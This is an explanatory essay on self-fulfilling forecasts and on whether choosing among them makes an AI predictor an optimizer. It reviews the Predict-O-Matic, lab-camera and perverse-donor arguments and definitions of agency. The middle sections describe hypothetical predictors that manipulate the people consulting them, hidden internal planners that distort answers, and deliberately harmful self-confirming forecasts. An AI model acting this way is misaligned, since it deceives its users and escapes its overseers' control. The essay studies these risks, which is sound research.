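# Does choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts turn a pure predictor into an optimizer?

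## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about people can change what it forecasts. Published polls move voters, economic outlooks move prices, and a rumour that a bank is about to fail can start a run on it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make the belief true. He illustrated it with an invented bank run, recounted in the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). A forecast can also make itself false. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a route will be clear, which leads drivers to switch to it and fill it up. The paper uses the term "performativity" for any causal influence of a prediction on its own target.

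A pure predictor is a forecaster, human or machine, that only reports how likely things are and has no stake in how they turn out. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building advanced AI systems this way. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, the "oracle AI", which makes forecasts about the world but does not pursue goals of its own. The hope, as described in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), is that a system that only reports its beliefs will not acquire the drive to reshape the world that makes goal-directed systems dangerous. But forecasts can be performative, meaning that they change outcomes because people act on them. Several different forecasts may then each come true if announced, and choosing one also settles how likely the event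 becomes. Some writers conclude that such a predictor is in effect an optimizer, steering the world towards one result over another. Whether that follows depends on some fairly simple mathematics about which forecasts come true.

### The reaction function

Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces for some event, and let f(p) be the probability that the event then has. The reaction function f sums up everything relevant about the audience: who sees the forecast, who believes it and what they do as a result. If nobody reacts, f is constant, and the forecaster has the ordinary job of estimating a fixed probability.

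Older philosophical definitions counted a prediction as self-fulfilling only if announcing it was sufficient to make it true. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, shows how much this leaves out with an imaginary election. Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each flip a coin. If an analyst predicts a Jones victory on television, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. The broadcast raises Jones's chance of winning from below 0.1% to above 99.9%. Because Jones could still lose, the older definitions do not count the prediction as self-fulfilling. Kopec's own definition depends only on whether, and by how much, announcing a prediction changes the probability of the predicted event.

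Now suppose a forecaster publishes p, the probability that a certain bank fails this week. Depositors take no notice of any figure up to 0.3, and the bank's chance of failing is then 0.20. Above 0.3 some of them start to withdraw their money, and f(p) rises in a straight line until it reaches 0.95 at p = 0.7. It stays at 0.95 for every higher forecast. The slope of the rising stretch is (0.95 − 0.20) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.875, so for p between 0.3 and 0.7

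f(p) = 0.20 + 1.875 × (p − 0.3).

A gradual rise of this sort is what one would expect from a crowd of people with different nerves. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, models bank runs as the work of "trackers", people who do whatever they expect others to do, each with a personal threshold at which she changes sides. If the thresholds lie spread out between 0.3 and 0.7, each small increase in the forecast tips a few more depositors into withdrawing. (His counterpart for traffic jams is the "hermit", who does the opposite of what she expects others to do.)

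### Three forecasts that come true

Most forecasts about this bank are wrong once announced. If the forecaster publishes 0.30, the chance of failure is 0.20. If she publishes 0.60, enough depositors withdraw to push it to about 0.76. A forecast p is self-consistent if it is correct once announced, which makes it a fixed point of f, where f(p) = p. This bank has three self-consistent forecasts. The first is 0.20, because announcing it leaves the chance of failure at 0.20. The second is 0.95, because announcing it sets off a run that makes it correct. The third is about 0.414, found by solving 0.20 + 1.875 × (p − 0.3) = p on the rising stretch of f.

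Others have used very similar cases. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with a smooth reaction function whose fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. In Heitzig's story, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced, though 0.8 would do so "only precariously".

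The instability appears when the forecaster revises her forecast. Suppose she announces a probability p, works out the probability f(p) that results, announces f(p) instead, and repeats the process.

| First forecast | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.364 | 0.320 | 0.238 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.716 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

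Forecasts of 0.40 and 0.50 are both close to the middle fixed point, but re-forecasting moves them away from it in opposite directions. The slope near 0.414 is 1.875, so an error of one percentage point in the forecast produces an error of 1.875 points in the next one, and errors keep growing by that factor each round while the forecasts remain on the rising stretch. Around 0.20 and 0.95 the function is flat, and a small error disappears in a single step. A fixed point is stable, meaning that re-forecasting returns to it after a small error, if the slope of f there is strictly between −1 and 1, and unstable if the slope is above 1 or below −1. In the bank run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the slopes at the three fixed points work out to 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so again only the middle one is unstable.

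The basin of a stable fixed point is the set of starting forecasts from which re-forecasting ends at that point. Here the unstable point, 0.414, is the boundary between two basins. A forecaster who repeatedly revises her forecast will end at 0.20 if she starts below it and at 0.95 if she starts above it. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that, for procedures of this type in general, the fixed point reached depends on contingent facts such as the starting point.

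An unstable forecast can still be an accurate one. If the forecaster rounds 0.414 to 0.41 and publishes it once, the chance of failure becomes 0.406, and few people would complain about an error of less than half a percentage point. The trouble comes only if she keeps revising. (The machine-learning literature uses the word differently. A "performatively stable" prediction there is one that needs no change in light of the data it brings about, which in the present setting covers all three fixed points, the middle one included.)

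### Why there is always at least one

It is not obvious that a self-consistent forecast has to exist, and for some time there was a respectable case that in general it does not. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Correcting for the reaction seems not to help, because the public will also react to the corrected forecast, and to each further correction.

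In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which nobody hears and which change nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. They considered a market in which a published price forecast affects suppliers' price expectations and, through them, the price itself. In another 1954 paper, Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters to the predicted winner or to the predicted loser. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon were the first to show that a public prediction can come true even when people react to it. Their condition was that the reaction function be continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.

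For a single probability, the proof can be shown on a graph. The horizontal axis is the forecast p and the vertical axis is the resulting probability f(p), both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) cannot be less than 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) cannot exceed 1. If f is continuous, its graph must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p. When the forecast covers more than two possible outcomes, p is a list of probabilities, and the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used.

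The theorem holds even if repeated revision of the forecast never converges. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck took it to mean that a correct public prediction is possible if the sequence of corrected forecasts converges. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this was a tempting mistake. A traffic forecast shows why. Let p be the announced probability that a road will be jammed, and let f(p) be the actual probability after the announcement. Suppose drivers avoid the road as p rises, so that f(p) is 0.9 for p up to 0.4, falls in a straight line to 0.1 at p = 0.6 and stays there. A forecaster who starts at 0.45 and keeps revising gets 0.7, then 0.1, then 0.9, and alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 from then on. This is the regress that had worried the pessimists. Yet 0.5 is a correct forecast, because f(0.5) = 0.5.

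The 1954 result assumes that f is continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think continuous reaction functions misdescribe how people behave, and conclude that the result rarely applies. A jump can eliminate the fixed point. If drivers use the road freely for any forecast below 0.5 and avoid it at 0.5 and above, so that f drops from 0.9 to 0.1, no announced forecast comes true. The objection has little force for the bank, because a forecaster who is unsure of the depositors' exact thresholds will have a smooth f even if each depositor switches abruptly. Moreover, if f never falls as p rises, the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which Heitzig uses for a related purpose, guarantees a fixed point even if f jumps. If all the depositors ran at exactly 0.5, the middle fixed point would vanish, but those at 0.20 and 0.95 would remain.

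A more practical problem is that the 1954 proofs give no efficient method for finding the number. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the whole reaction function, including how far suppliers will believe her, and may therefore never discover a correct forecast that does exist. Perdomo (2025) removes much of this difficulty in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He shows how to learn a forecasting rule by publishing predictions and observing what follows, without knowing f in advance or assuming that it is continuous. However, the rule may have to randomize among forecasts, and it is correct only in the weaker sense that its errors average out to nearly zero under each of a chosen collection of statistical tests.

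### Accuracy does not choose

These results don't guarantee that there is only one self-consistent forecast. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, repeated decades later that "at least one" correct prediction exists in most cases. If every change in the forecast changes the probability by a smaller amount, smaller by at least some fixed proportion, then a theorem of Stefan Banach guarantees exactly one fixed point. The bank example doesn't meet this condition because of its slope of 1.875. A function that only falls, like the one for the traffic jam, can cross the diagonal only once. To cross it several times, f must somewhere rise at least as fast as the forecast does, which is typical of situations in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. How many people see and believe the forecast also affects the slope, and with it the number of fixed points. Economists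 returned to the problem in the 1980s with models of "sunspot" equilibria, in which an economy has several possible outcomes and expectations determine which one occurs.

All three self-consistent forecasts are exactly accurate, so a pure predictor can't choose among them by accuracy. If the forecaster announces 0.20 for each of a thousand banks with this same reaction function, about 200 of them fail. If she announces 0.414, about 414 fail, and if she announces 0.95, about 950 do. An auditor comparing her forecasts with the results would find no error in any of the three cases, though they differ by hundreds of failed banks.

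Scoring the forecasts does not obviously help either. A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who cannot influence the event gets her best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. The log score, the usual example, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened, so a 0.20 forecast of failure earns ln 0.80 ≈ −0.22 if the bank survives and ln 0.20 ≈ −1.61 if it fails. Each of the three fixed points is the best report if the bank's chance of failure is taken as given at that value. For example, 0.95 is the best report if the chance is taken to be 0.95. However, the fixed points' expected scores are not equal, which matters if someone rewards the predictor for the results of its own announcements.

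An accurate forecast can still be useless. Perdomo proves that a predictor can match outcomes perfectly, under every bounded test, while explaining none of the variation in them. For example, a school might predict a 0.5 chance of passing for every pupil, and its teachers might respond in a way that makes each result a coin flip. The predictions would be correct, but the teachers couldn't use them to identify who needs help. This can happen even when different predictions would have led to results that were much easier to foresee. The debate that began with Morgenstern was about whether a public forecast could be right at all. In the bank example, any of three forecasts would be right, and the forecaster still has to choose one to publish.

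## The argument that a pure predictor ends up steering

The view that this choice amounts to steering owes much of its fame to a short story. In October 2019 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI safety. In the story, a start-up is building a machine that will answer anyone's questions about the future, on any subject. The people around it disagree about what the machine will do once everyone has one, and Demski did not mean any of them to speak for him.

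### The Predict-O-Matic

An intern is worried and tells the founder that once everybody consults the machine, its answers will move share prices and votes, so it can't be a passive observer. It will also often have several valid answers, each leading to a different future, and will have to choose one somehow. The founder first suggests choosing at random. The intern objects that the fate of companies and nations should not be left to chance, and wants to teach the machine human values so that it picks the best future. The founder thinks nobody would trust such a machine, and decides that it will instead give the answer with the smallest expected error, breaking exact ties alphabetically.

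This sounds neutral, and the intern first imagines calm markets and moderate politicians. But moderate politics may not be the easiest kind to predict, and a thriving economy may give people more freedom to do unexpected things. The intern ends up thinking of George Orwell's boot stamping on a human face forever, "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error" (quoted in Nuño Sempere, 2020, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*).

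The intern then asks an engineer whether a predictor can reduce its errors by changing the world to fit its predictions, as well as by changing its predictions to fit the world. Someone who asks the machine what groceries she will use next week may well buy what it lists. The engineer replies that optimization is just a procedure that adjusts the machine after each error, and that it is a mistake to picture a person trying to accomplish something. The intern points out that the adjustments still leave the machine with some strategy for answering questions, which might include manipulating the people who ask.

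Demski had already raised the puzzle in his essay *Partial Agency*. When our beliefs and reality don't match, we change our beliefs, so we optimize for truth "only in one direction". But a loss function (the error score that training reduces) only measures the mismatch, and it isn't obvious why training should reduce it only by changing the predictions and not by changing the world. His answer is that training evaluates each hypothesis one instance at a time.

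In the story, an economist compares the training process to a decision market, where traders bet on what each possible decision would lead to and the prices guide the choice. If strategies inside the machine compete in a similar way, one that predicts badly today to make people more predictable tomorrow will lose to one that predicts well today. This gives some reason to worry less about long-term schemes, but it doesn't rule out self-fulfilling forecasts, because they sacrifice no accuracy.

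A mathematician doubts that the machine looks for self-fulfilling prophecies. A system trained by reward would work out which outputs bring the most reward, but the Predict-O-Matic's training only makes its outputs more like what it has observed. This might make its predictions drift into a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they might equally go round in circles, as the revised traffic forecast did, or wander forever. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) quotes a further point from the engineer: "The answer to a question isn't really separate from the expected observation." The machine keeps and reports one probability for an event, with no separate estimate of how likely the event would be if the machine predicted it.

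Later the economist decides that a prediction market, where traders bet on events, is a better and more worrying comparison for the training process. A trader who can influence events has an incentive to bet on something unlikely, such as an assassination or streets flooded with jelly beans, and then make it happen. If strategies inside the machine compete for credit, a strategy may gain by causing events that only it predicted. This would make the world less predictable to everyone else, which is the opposite of what the intern feared. The engineer speculates that the machine might even end up maximizing prediction error.

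At the end, the point of view moves inside the machine, to a large cluster of connections that thinks strategically. The cluster distorts some outputs for its own purposes, but the learning algorithm keeps it because the information it supplies adds more accuracy than the distortions remove. This danger has little to do with the one the intern raised, because a hidden planner could distort answers even if every question had exactly one self-consistent answer.

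### A camera in an AI lab

A LessWrong user called interstice had made the argument more directly in January 2019, in *Predictors as Agents*. The post describes a predictor connected to a video camera in an AI laboratory. The predictor receives the camera's images and outputs a probability distribution over future images. Training reduces the gap between this distribution and what the camera later records, with less weight on the more distant future.

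The researchers in the lab start asking the predictor how a line of research or a hiring decision would turn out. They act on the answers, so its predictions affect what the camera will record. A powerful enough predictor learns this and includes its own predictions in its model of the lab. It then has to output a fixed point to be accurate. interstice bases the claim that one exists on the theory of reflective oracles, which are idealized machines that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the machines. The fixed point may have to involve some randomness.

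A complex environment will have several fixed points. The predictor will probably score better on some than on others, because some futures are more random or take more computation to work out. So interstice concludes that the predictor will output the fixed point on which it scores best.

The post illustrates this with two colleagues, Alice and Bob, who suspect each other of plotting. Bob asks the predictor what Alice will do. If it predicts that she will publicly denounce him, he takes this as confirmation and spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him on an important issue, he concludes that he was wrong about her and tries to make up, and she supports him. Suppose that the forecast of denunciation comes true 95 times in 100 and the forecast of support only 80 times in 100. By interstice's reasoning, the predictor will then forecast denunciation,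 although nobody in the lab wanted that outcome or gave the predictor any preference for it.

The extreme case in the post is a speech that makes its listeners repeat it and then kill themselves, or become very predictable in some other way. A vastly superhuman predictor could find such a speech if one exists. Interstice admits that this is unclear, but makes the broader claim that the set of fixed points is probably very large and that optimizing over a very large set can produce extreme results. The same could happen inside a single AI system in which one part predicts and another pursues some objective. The predictor could steer the whole system towards predictable situations, even if that made the system worse at achieving its objective. To interstice, this seemed to weaken the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, since one couldn't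 attach an arbitrary predictor to an arbitrary goal and count on it to serve the goal well.

The post now begins with a notice from interstice that the argument is wrong, because training would roughly preserve a model's mixture of forecasts instead of shifting it towards the easier one. Alice and Bob are still a good example of two forecasts that would each come true, but the author has withdrawn the claim about which one the predictor would make.

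### The perverse donor

Also in 2019, Stuart Armstrong argued that "self-confirming" predictions, his term for self-consistent forecasts, can be arbitrarily bad. He starts with a thought experiment, *Predicting perverse donors*. A rich donor is willing to give up to £2,000,000 to your cause and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks you to predict the size of the gift, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than you predicted. The only accurate prediction is zero, which gets you nothing. If the donor instead adds £1 to whatever you predict, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

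Neither result depends on the amount on the original cheque or the size of the adjustment, which could be £100 or a penny. A forecaster who meets many such donors and corrects her forecast after each one will lower it a pound at a time until it reaches zero. If she decides to tolerate errors of £1, every prediction from zero to £2,000,000 is acceptable. The average of these is £1,000,000, the same as the original cheque, but Armstrong points out that this is a coincidence of the numbers he chose.

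The bank had three accurate forecasts, but each donor leaves only one, so the predictor has no choice among fixed points here. The example therefore supports a different point from interstice's: accuracy alone can move the outcome far from what would have happened without a forecast.

Armstrong does not expect many donors to behave like this. Real gifts depend on purposes and budgets, and where predictions confirm themselves, as in politics, the outcome could often have easily gone either way. He is more worried about predictions that give people new ideas. Suppose the owner of a million-dollar company that makes $100,000 a year asks a capable AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI answers zero, the owner assumes it has foreseen some disaster and gives up, and the company folds. If it answers $10 million, he looks for any project that could earn that much, finds one enormous gamble,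 and cancels everything else to pay for it, and the gamble succeeds.

A third answer is £192,116,518,914.20. Splitting the digits into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and replacing each number with the letter at that place in the alphabet gives SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then produces exactly the predicted profit. According to Armstrong, the AI might only recognize that this number would come true. It needn't be malicious or aim to build anything.

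Armstrong thinks that whether a predictor would ever give such an answer depends on how self-confirming the exotic forecasts are compared with the ordinary ones, and on whether the predictor could find them. A commenter objected that a naive predictor trained on past sequences couldn't find them, because the past contains no examples of them. Armstrong replied that it could learn gradually. Even ordinary forecasts change behaviour a little, so a predictor that learns to prefer the most self-confirming of them also gains practice in influencing people, and the exotic forecasts would extend that practice.

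### The argument in seven premises

Put together, the stories suggest an argument with seven premises.

1. Forecasts influence the outcomes they are about.
2. A capable predictor that seeks accuracy lands on a fixed point.
3. In rich settings there are many fixed points, and they lead to different outcomes.
4. Something settles which of them the predictor announces.
5. Whatever settles it systematically favours some kinds of outcome.
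6. Systematically favouring some kinds of outcome is optimization, or having a goal.
7. At superhuman skill, this is dangerous.

The stories do not support all of these equally.

| Premise | Predict-O-Matic | Lab camera | Donor and company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Influence | Illustrates it | Illustrates it | Illustrates it |
| 2. Landing on a fixed point | Characters disagree | Assumes it of a powerful predictor | Assumes it |
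| 3. Many fixed points | Assumes it | Illustrates it with Alice and Bob | Illustrates it with the company only |
| 4. Something settles which | Illustrates it with the founder's rule | Assumes that the best score does | Leaves the mechanism mostly open |
| 5. Systematic favour | Characters disagree | Argues for it; author later withdrew | Suggests it for a predictor that learns gradually |
| 6. Favour is optimization | Characters disagree | Assumes it | Does without it |
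| 7. Danger | Illustrates it with the boot | Illustrates it with the speech | Illustrates it with the coded profit |

The first premise has support outside fiction. Sempere cites a projection from the summer of 2014 that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. It proved far too high, and people later credited it with helping to prompt the international response that contained the epidemic. He also quotes a newspaper article about James Comey, the FBI director who told Congress shortly before the 2016 US election that he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. Comey later acknowledged that he had assumed she would win and that this influenced his decision.

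For the third premise, Sempere cites an election-forecasting paper with a proof that at least one published forecast will both come true and leave the winner unchanged. Other forecasts may also come true but defeat the candidate who would have won if nobody had published a forecast. The paper's figure has two such fixed points, but this shows only that they are mathematically possible, not that real elections often have them.

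John_Maxwell challenges the second premise. He expects a learning system to treat data about itself like any other data. A human stock analyst who is about to call a company overvalued may consider that her column will make investors sell, and look instead for a column that will still be true after people read it. Maxwell argues that this check is an additional function that ordinary prediction doesn't include. Without it, the predictor fits its data and reports the result, whether or not the report will come true once announced.

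Demski replied in the comments that the problem remains. If a system explicitly searches for fixed points, the search provides "handles" on the world, because something has to select which prophecy to make true. A system that doesn't search may still end up at a fixed point. He imagines a person who often asks the machine what he is going to do, and who tends to do what it predicts if he can see how. His behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and its next predictions work even better as suggestions. Together they arrive at a fixed point without any part of the machine searching for one. The second premise can therefore be true of some predictors that don't search, but it isn't true of all of them.

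Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, gave a small model of such drift in the same discussion. There are two possible outcomes, A and B. If the predictor announces A, then A happens with probability 99%, and if it announces B, then B always happens. The predictor doesn't account for its own influence. It treats A as happening at a fixed rate, estimates that rate from past outcomes, and announces A that often. Kosoy shows that it will end up announcing B, the more reliable outcome, practically all the time, even though it never compares the two. If it announces A half the time, A happens only 49.5% of the time, so the estimate falls, the predictor announces A less often, and the estimate falls again.

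However, this happens because zero is the only self-consistent rate. If announcing A also made A certain, every rate would be self-consistent and nothing would push the predictor either way. Kosoy's model shows a predictor moving to the only fixed point, but does not show that it would prefer one fixed point over others.

The fourth premise is hard to deny. If there are several fixed points and the predictor announces one, something determined which one, even if it was only a random number or the starting point of a calculation. From here on, "tie-break rule" means whatever determines which fixed point is announced, whether or not anyone designed it.

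The fifth premise does not follow from the fourth. Suppose a forecaster always announces the lowest self-consistent number. If she is asked how likely the bank from the earlier example is to fail, she says 0.20, and it probably survives. If she is instead asked how likely it is to survive, the self-consistent answers are 0.05, 0.586 and 0.80, so she says 0.05, and the bank almost certainly fails. Her rule is systematic but favours neither outcome. The same is true of the founder's alphabetical order. His main rule, choosing the forecast with the smallest expected error, does favour a kind of outcome, because it depends on how predictable each future would be.

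Real examples of this are scarce. Sempere's example of a push towards predictability is the introduction of permanent surnames, which made people easier to tax and conscript. But states imposed surnames deliberately, and announcing a forecast played no part in it. He ends by asking readers for more examples of prediction systems that make the world more predictable.

This argument can lead to two conclusions. The weaker one is that the predictor affects which outcome occurs. This requires only the first four premises, and it is plainly true when a predictor announces one of several fixed points. The effect can be large. If a forecaster chooses at random among the three self-consistent forecasts for each of a thousand banks, about 521 of them fail, compared with about 200 if she always announces 0.20. Her random choices cause hundreds more banks to fail, even though she does not favor any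 kind of outcome when making them.

The strong conclusion, that the predictor pursues certain outcomes, also needs the fifth and sixth premises. A predictor can be dangerous without pursuing outcomes, since in Armstrong's examples a forecast can do great harm just by being accurate. But a predictor that pursued outcomes would be much more dangerous than one that occasionally happened to make a harmful forecast, because it could keep finding new ways to reach those outcomes when circumstances changed. The intern and the engineer's argument over the word "optimize" was about whether a tie-break rule that favours predictable futures would amount to pursuing outcomes.

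## Selecting, optimizing and having a goal

Demski had complained about loose use of the word "optimize" in another 2019 post, *Selection vs Control*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski thinks this conflates two activities, selection and control. In selection, an algorithm such as simulated annealing builds one candidate solution after another, finds out how good each one is, and outputs a single choice at the end. The simplest form of selection is a filter, which accepts some candidates and rejects others. In control, a system such as a heat-seeking missile follows only one path. The missile adjusts its course in response to sensor readings, and every adjustment counts. The other paths it might have flown are hypothetical, so how well it did depends on which of them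 one compares it with.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it gets one attempt at each game, but it chooses its moves by searching through many possible ones. Demski compares the difference between selection and control to the difference between a map and a territory. A search can only find the option that looks best in its model, while a controller's success depends on what happens in the world.

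A forecaster looking for self-consistent forecasts is selecting. She considers each number p from 0 to 1, uses her model of the depositors to work out what would happen if she announced it, and keeps the numbers for which f(p) = p. For the bank, this filter leaves 0.20, 0.414 and 0.95. The numbers she considers privately affect no one. If she instead publishes every revision, each one influences the depositors, and she is doing something closer to control, because she observes an error, adjusts and observes again.

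The filter treats all three forecasts alike. Whether the forecaster is optimizing for anything besides accuracy therefore depends on her tie-break rule.

### Four rules for one bank

Suppose she chooses among the three self-consistent forecasts by one of four rules. She can pick one at random with equal probability, pick the smallest, pick the one nearest to the last forecast she published, or pick the one with the best expected score. Under the log score, the last rule selects 0.95, because that forecast leaves the least doubt about what will happen.

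Two changes to the example show what each rule responds to. The first, used earlier, is to ask how likely the bank is to survive instead of how likely it is to fail. This rewording changes nothing about the bank or its depositors. Heitzig calls a rule "value-symmetric" if its result stays the same under this rewording.

The second change is to mirror the public's reaction, so that reassuring forecasts have the strong effect that alarming ones had before. If we instead supposed that alarming forecasts make the bank safer, perhaps because they prompt the central bank to step in, f would only fall, as it did for the traffic jam, and there would be a single fixed point and so no choice to make. With the mirrored reaction, any forecast of failure up to 0.3 leaves the bank with a 0.05 chance of failing, any forecast of 0.7 or more raises this to 0.80, and f rises in a straight line in between.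 The self-consistent forecasts of failure are now 0.05, 0.586 and 0.80.

The table shows the bank's chance of failing in each case. For the third rule, it assumes that the last published forecast gave a 0.25 chance of failure.

| Rule | Original example | Question asks about survival | Mirrored reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.52 on average | 0.52 on average | 0.48 on average |
| Smallest number | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
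| Nearest to last forecast | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Best expected score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Rewording the question reverses the result of the smallest-number rule but not that of the best-score rule. Mirroring the reaction reverses only the best-score rule's result, from almost certain bank failure to almost certain survival. The best-score rule therefore favours whichever outcome can be made more certain, and has no bias towards failure.

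The nearest-forecast row is misleading because a forecaster who wanted the bank to survive would produce the same three numbers. To tell the two apart, we have to change the last forecast. If it had been 0.90, a forecaster following the nearest-forecast rule would announce 0.95 in the original example, which would almost certainly make the bank fail, whereas one who wanted the bank to survive would still announce 0.20.

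The smallest-number rule can be misleading too. If people only ask about failure, the rule leads to the safest available result under both reactions, so it appears to favour survival.

### Reaching a target from many starting points

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, and continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way. One of its examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. Similarly, if someone removes a wall from a half-built house overnight, the builders will put it back. A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit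 if it is knocked slightly off course.

This definition doesn't require a mind, or even a clear division between the optimizer and what it acts on. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, though only weakly. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball there makes the system more robust, because the robot could lift the ball over a barrier. Flint also considers how easily one could redirect a system. Altering a few entries in the robot's memory would make it take the ball somewhere else, but no comparably small change would redirect a ball without a robot.

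Repeated public re-forecasting fits the definition because it settles at one of the two stable fixed points, much like a ball settling at one of two low points in a valley. The definition is easy to meet, since the process never compares the two results. The wiki page *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring" optimization. Most definitions include them, although people usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive.

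The nearest-forecast rule doesn't do even this much, and the coin toss has no target. Under the nearest-forecast rule, a forecaster who last announced 0.50 would now announce 0.414, the nearest fixed point, although continued re-forecasting would have taken her to 0.95. A large enough disturbance to her last forecast changes the result, and nothing in the rule corrects the change.

The other two rules give the same result whatever the last forecast was, but changing one word redirects either of them. Replacing "smallest" with "largest" moves the announcement from 0.20 to 0.95. Replacing "best" with "worst" moves it from 0.95 to 0.414, which leaves the outcome most uncertain. By Flint's standard, both rules steer the bank. But the smallest-number rule stops steering it towards survival when someone rewords the question. This suggests that where a system ends up is not enough to identify its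 goal.

### Would it act differently if its effects changed?

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that Flint's definition does not specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water completely, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

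The paper makes this precise using causal models with two layers. One contains ordinary variables, such as the direction a mouse takes and whether it finds cheese. The other contains a "mechanism" for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on the others. The mouse's mechanism is its rule for choosing a direction. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, in a way the system can learn about, and checks whether other mechanisms change in response. If the cheese is usually on the right and the experimenter moves it to the left, the mouse's rule changes.

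Suppose that the mechanism behind a variable D responds to a change in the mechanism behind a variable W. The paper classifies D as a decision, and W as something the agent values for its own sake, if two conditions hold:

1. D's mechanism still responds when W has no further effects. This rules out things that matter only as a means to something else.
2. D's mechanism stops responding when D has no effects. This rules out responses that have nothing to do with what D brings about.

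The second condition matters for predictors. In a model with only two variables, the forecast and the bank's fate, a forecaster using any of the four rules changes her announcement if the depositors start to behave differently. But she would also change it if her forecast had no effect on the bank. If nobody read it and the bank's chance of failure rose from 0.20 to 0.30, she would report 0.30. She is responding to changes at the bank rather than trying to influence it, so the test does not count her as an agent in this model.

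Her score can be added as a third variable. If the scoring changed to give a large bonus for uncertain outcomes, a forecaster using the best-score rule would switch to 0.414, while the other three rules would work as before. If every forecast earned the same score, changes in the scoring would no longer affect her choice. Both conditions hold, so under the best-score rule she is an agent whose objective is the score, and the bank's fate is only a means to it. If the score no longer depended on what happened to the bank, she would have no reason to take the depositors into account.

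Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a standard reinforcement learning design, in which an "actor" chooses actions using estimates from a "critic" of how much reward each would bring. Their method classifies the critic as an agent whose objective is to keep the squared error of its estimates small, although it only makes estimates.

Their proof that the method works also assumes that when several policies are equally good, the agent always picks the first in some fixed order, so that it never switches without a reason. A tie-break rule like the founder's alphabetical order therefore fits their account of an agent and does not reveal an additional goal.

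Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the process that created it. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, so it isn't an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. The paper says the same of most policies learned by reinforcement, which stop changing when training ends. A trained predictor might likewise not count as an agent when considered without its training process.

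### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with n options, it is

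MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D | s) − log(1/n)].

Here s is the situation, D is the option the system actually takes, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. π_β is a model of how something pursuing a goal U would behave, where U gives a value to each result:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

with the sum running over all the options d′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. For any given level of success, it is the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so it builds in no further assumptions. In words, MEG is how much better one can predict the system by supposing that it pursues U, with whatever competence fits best, than by guessing at random.

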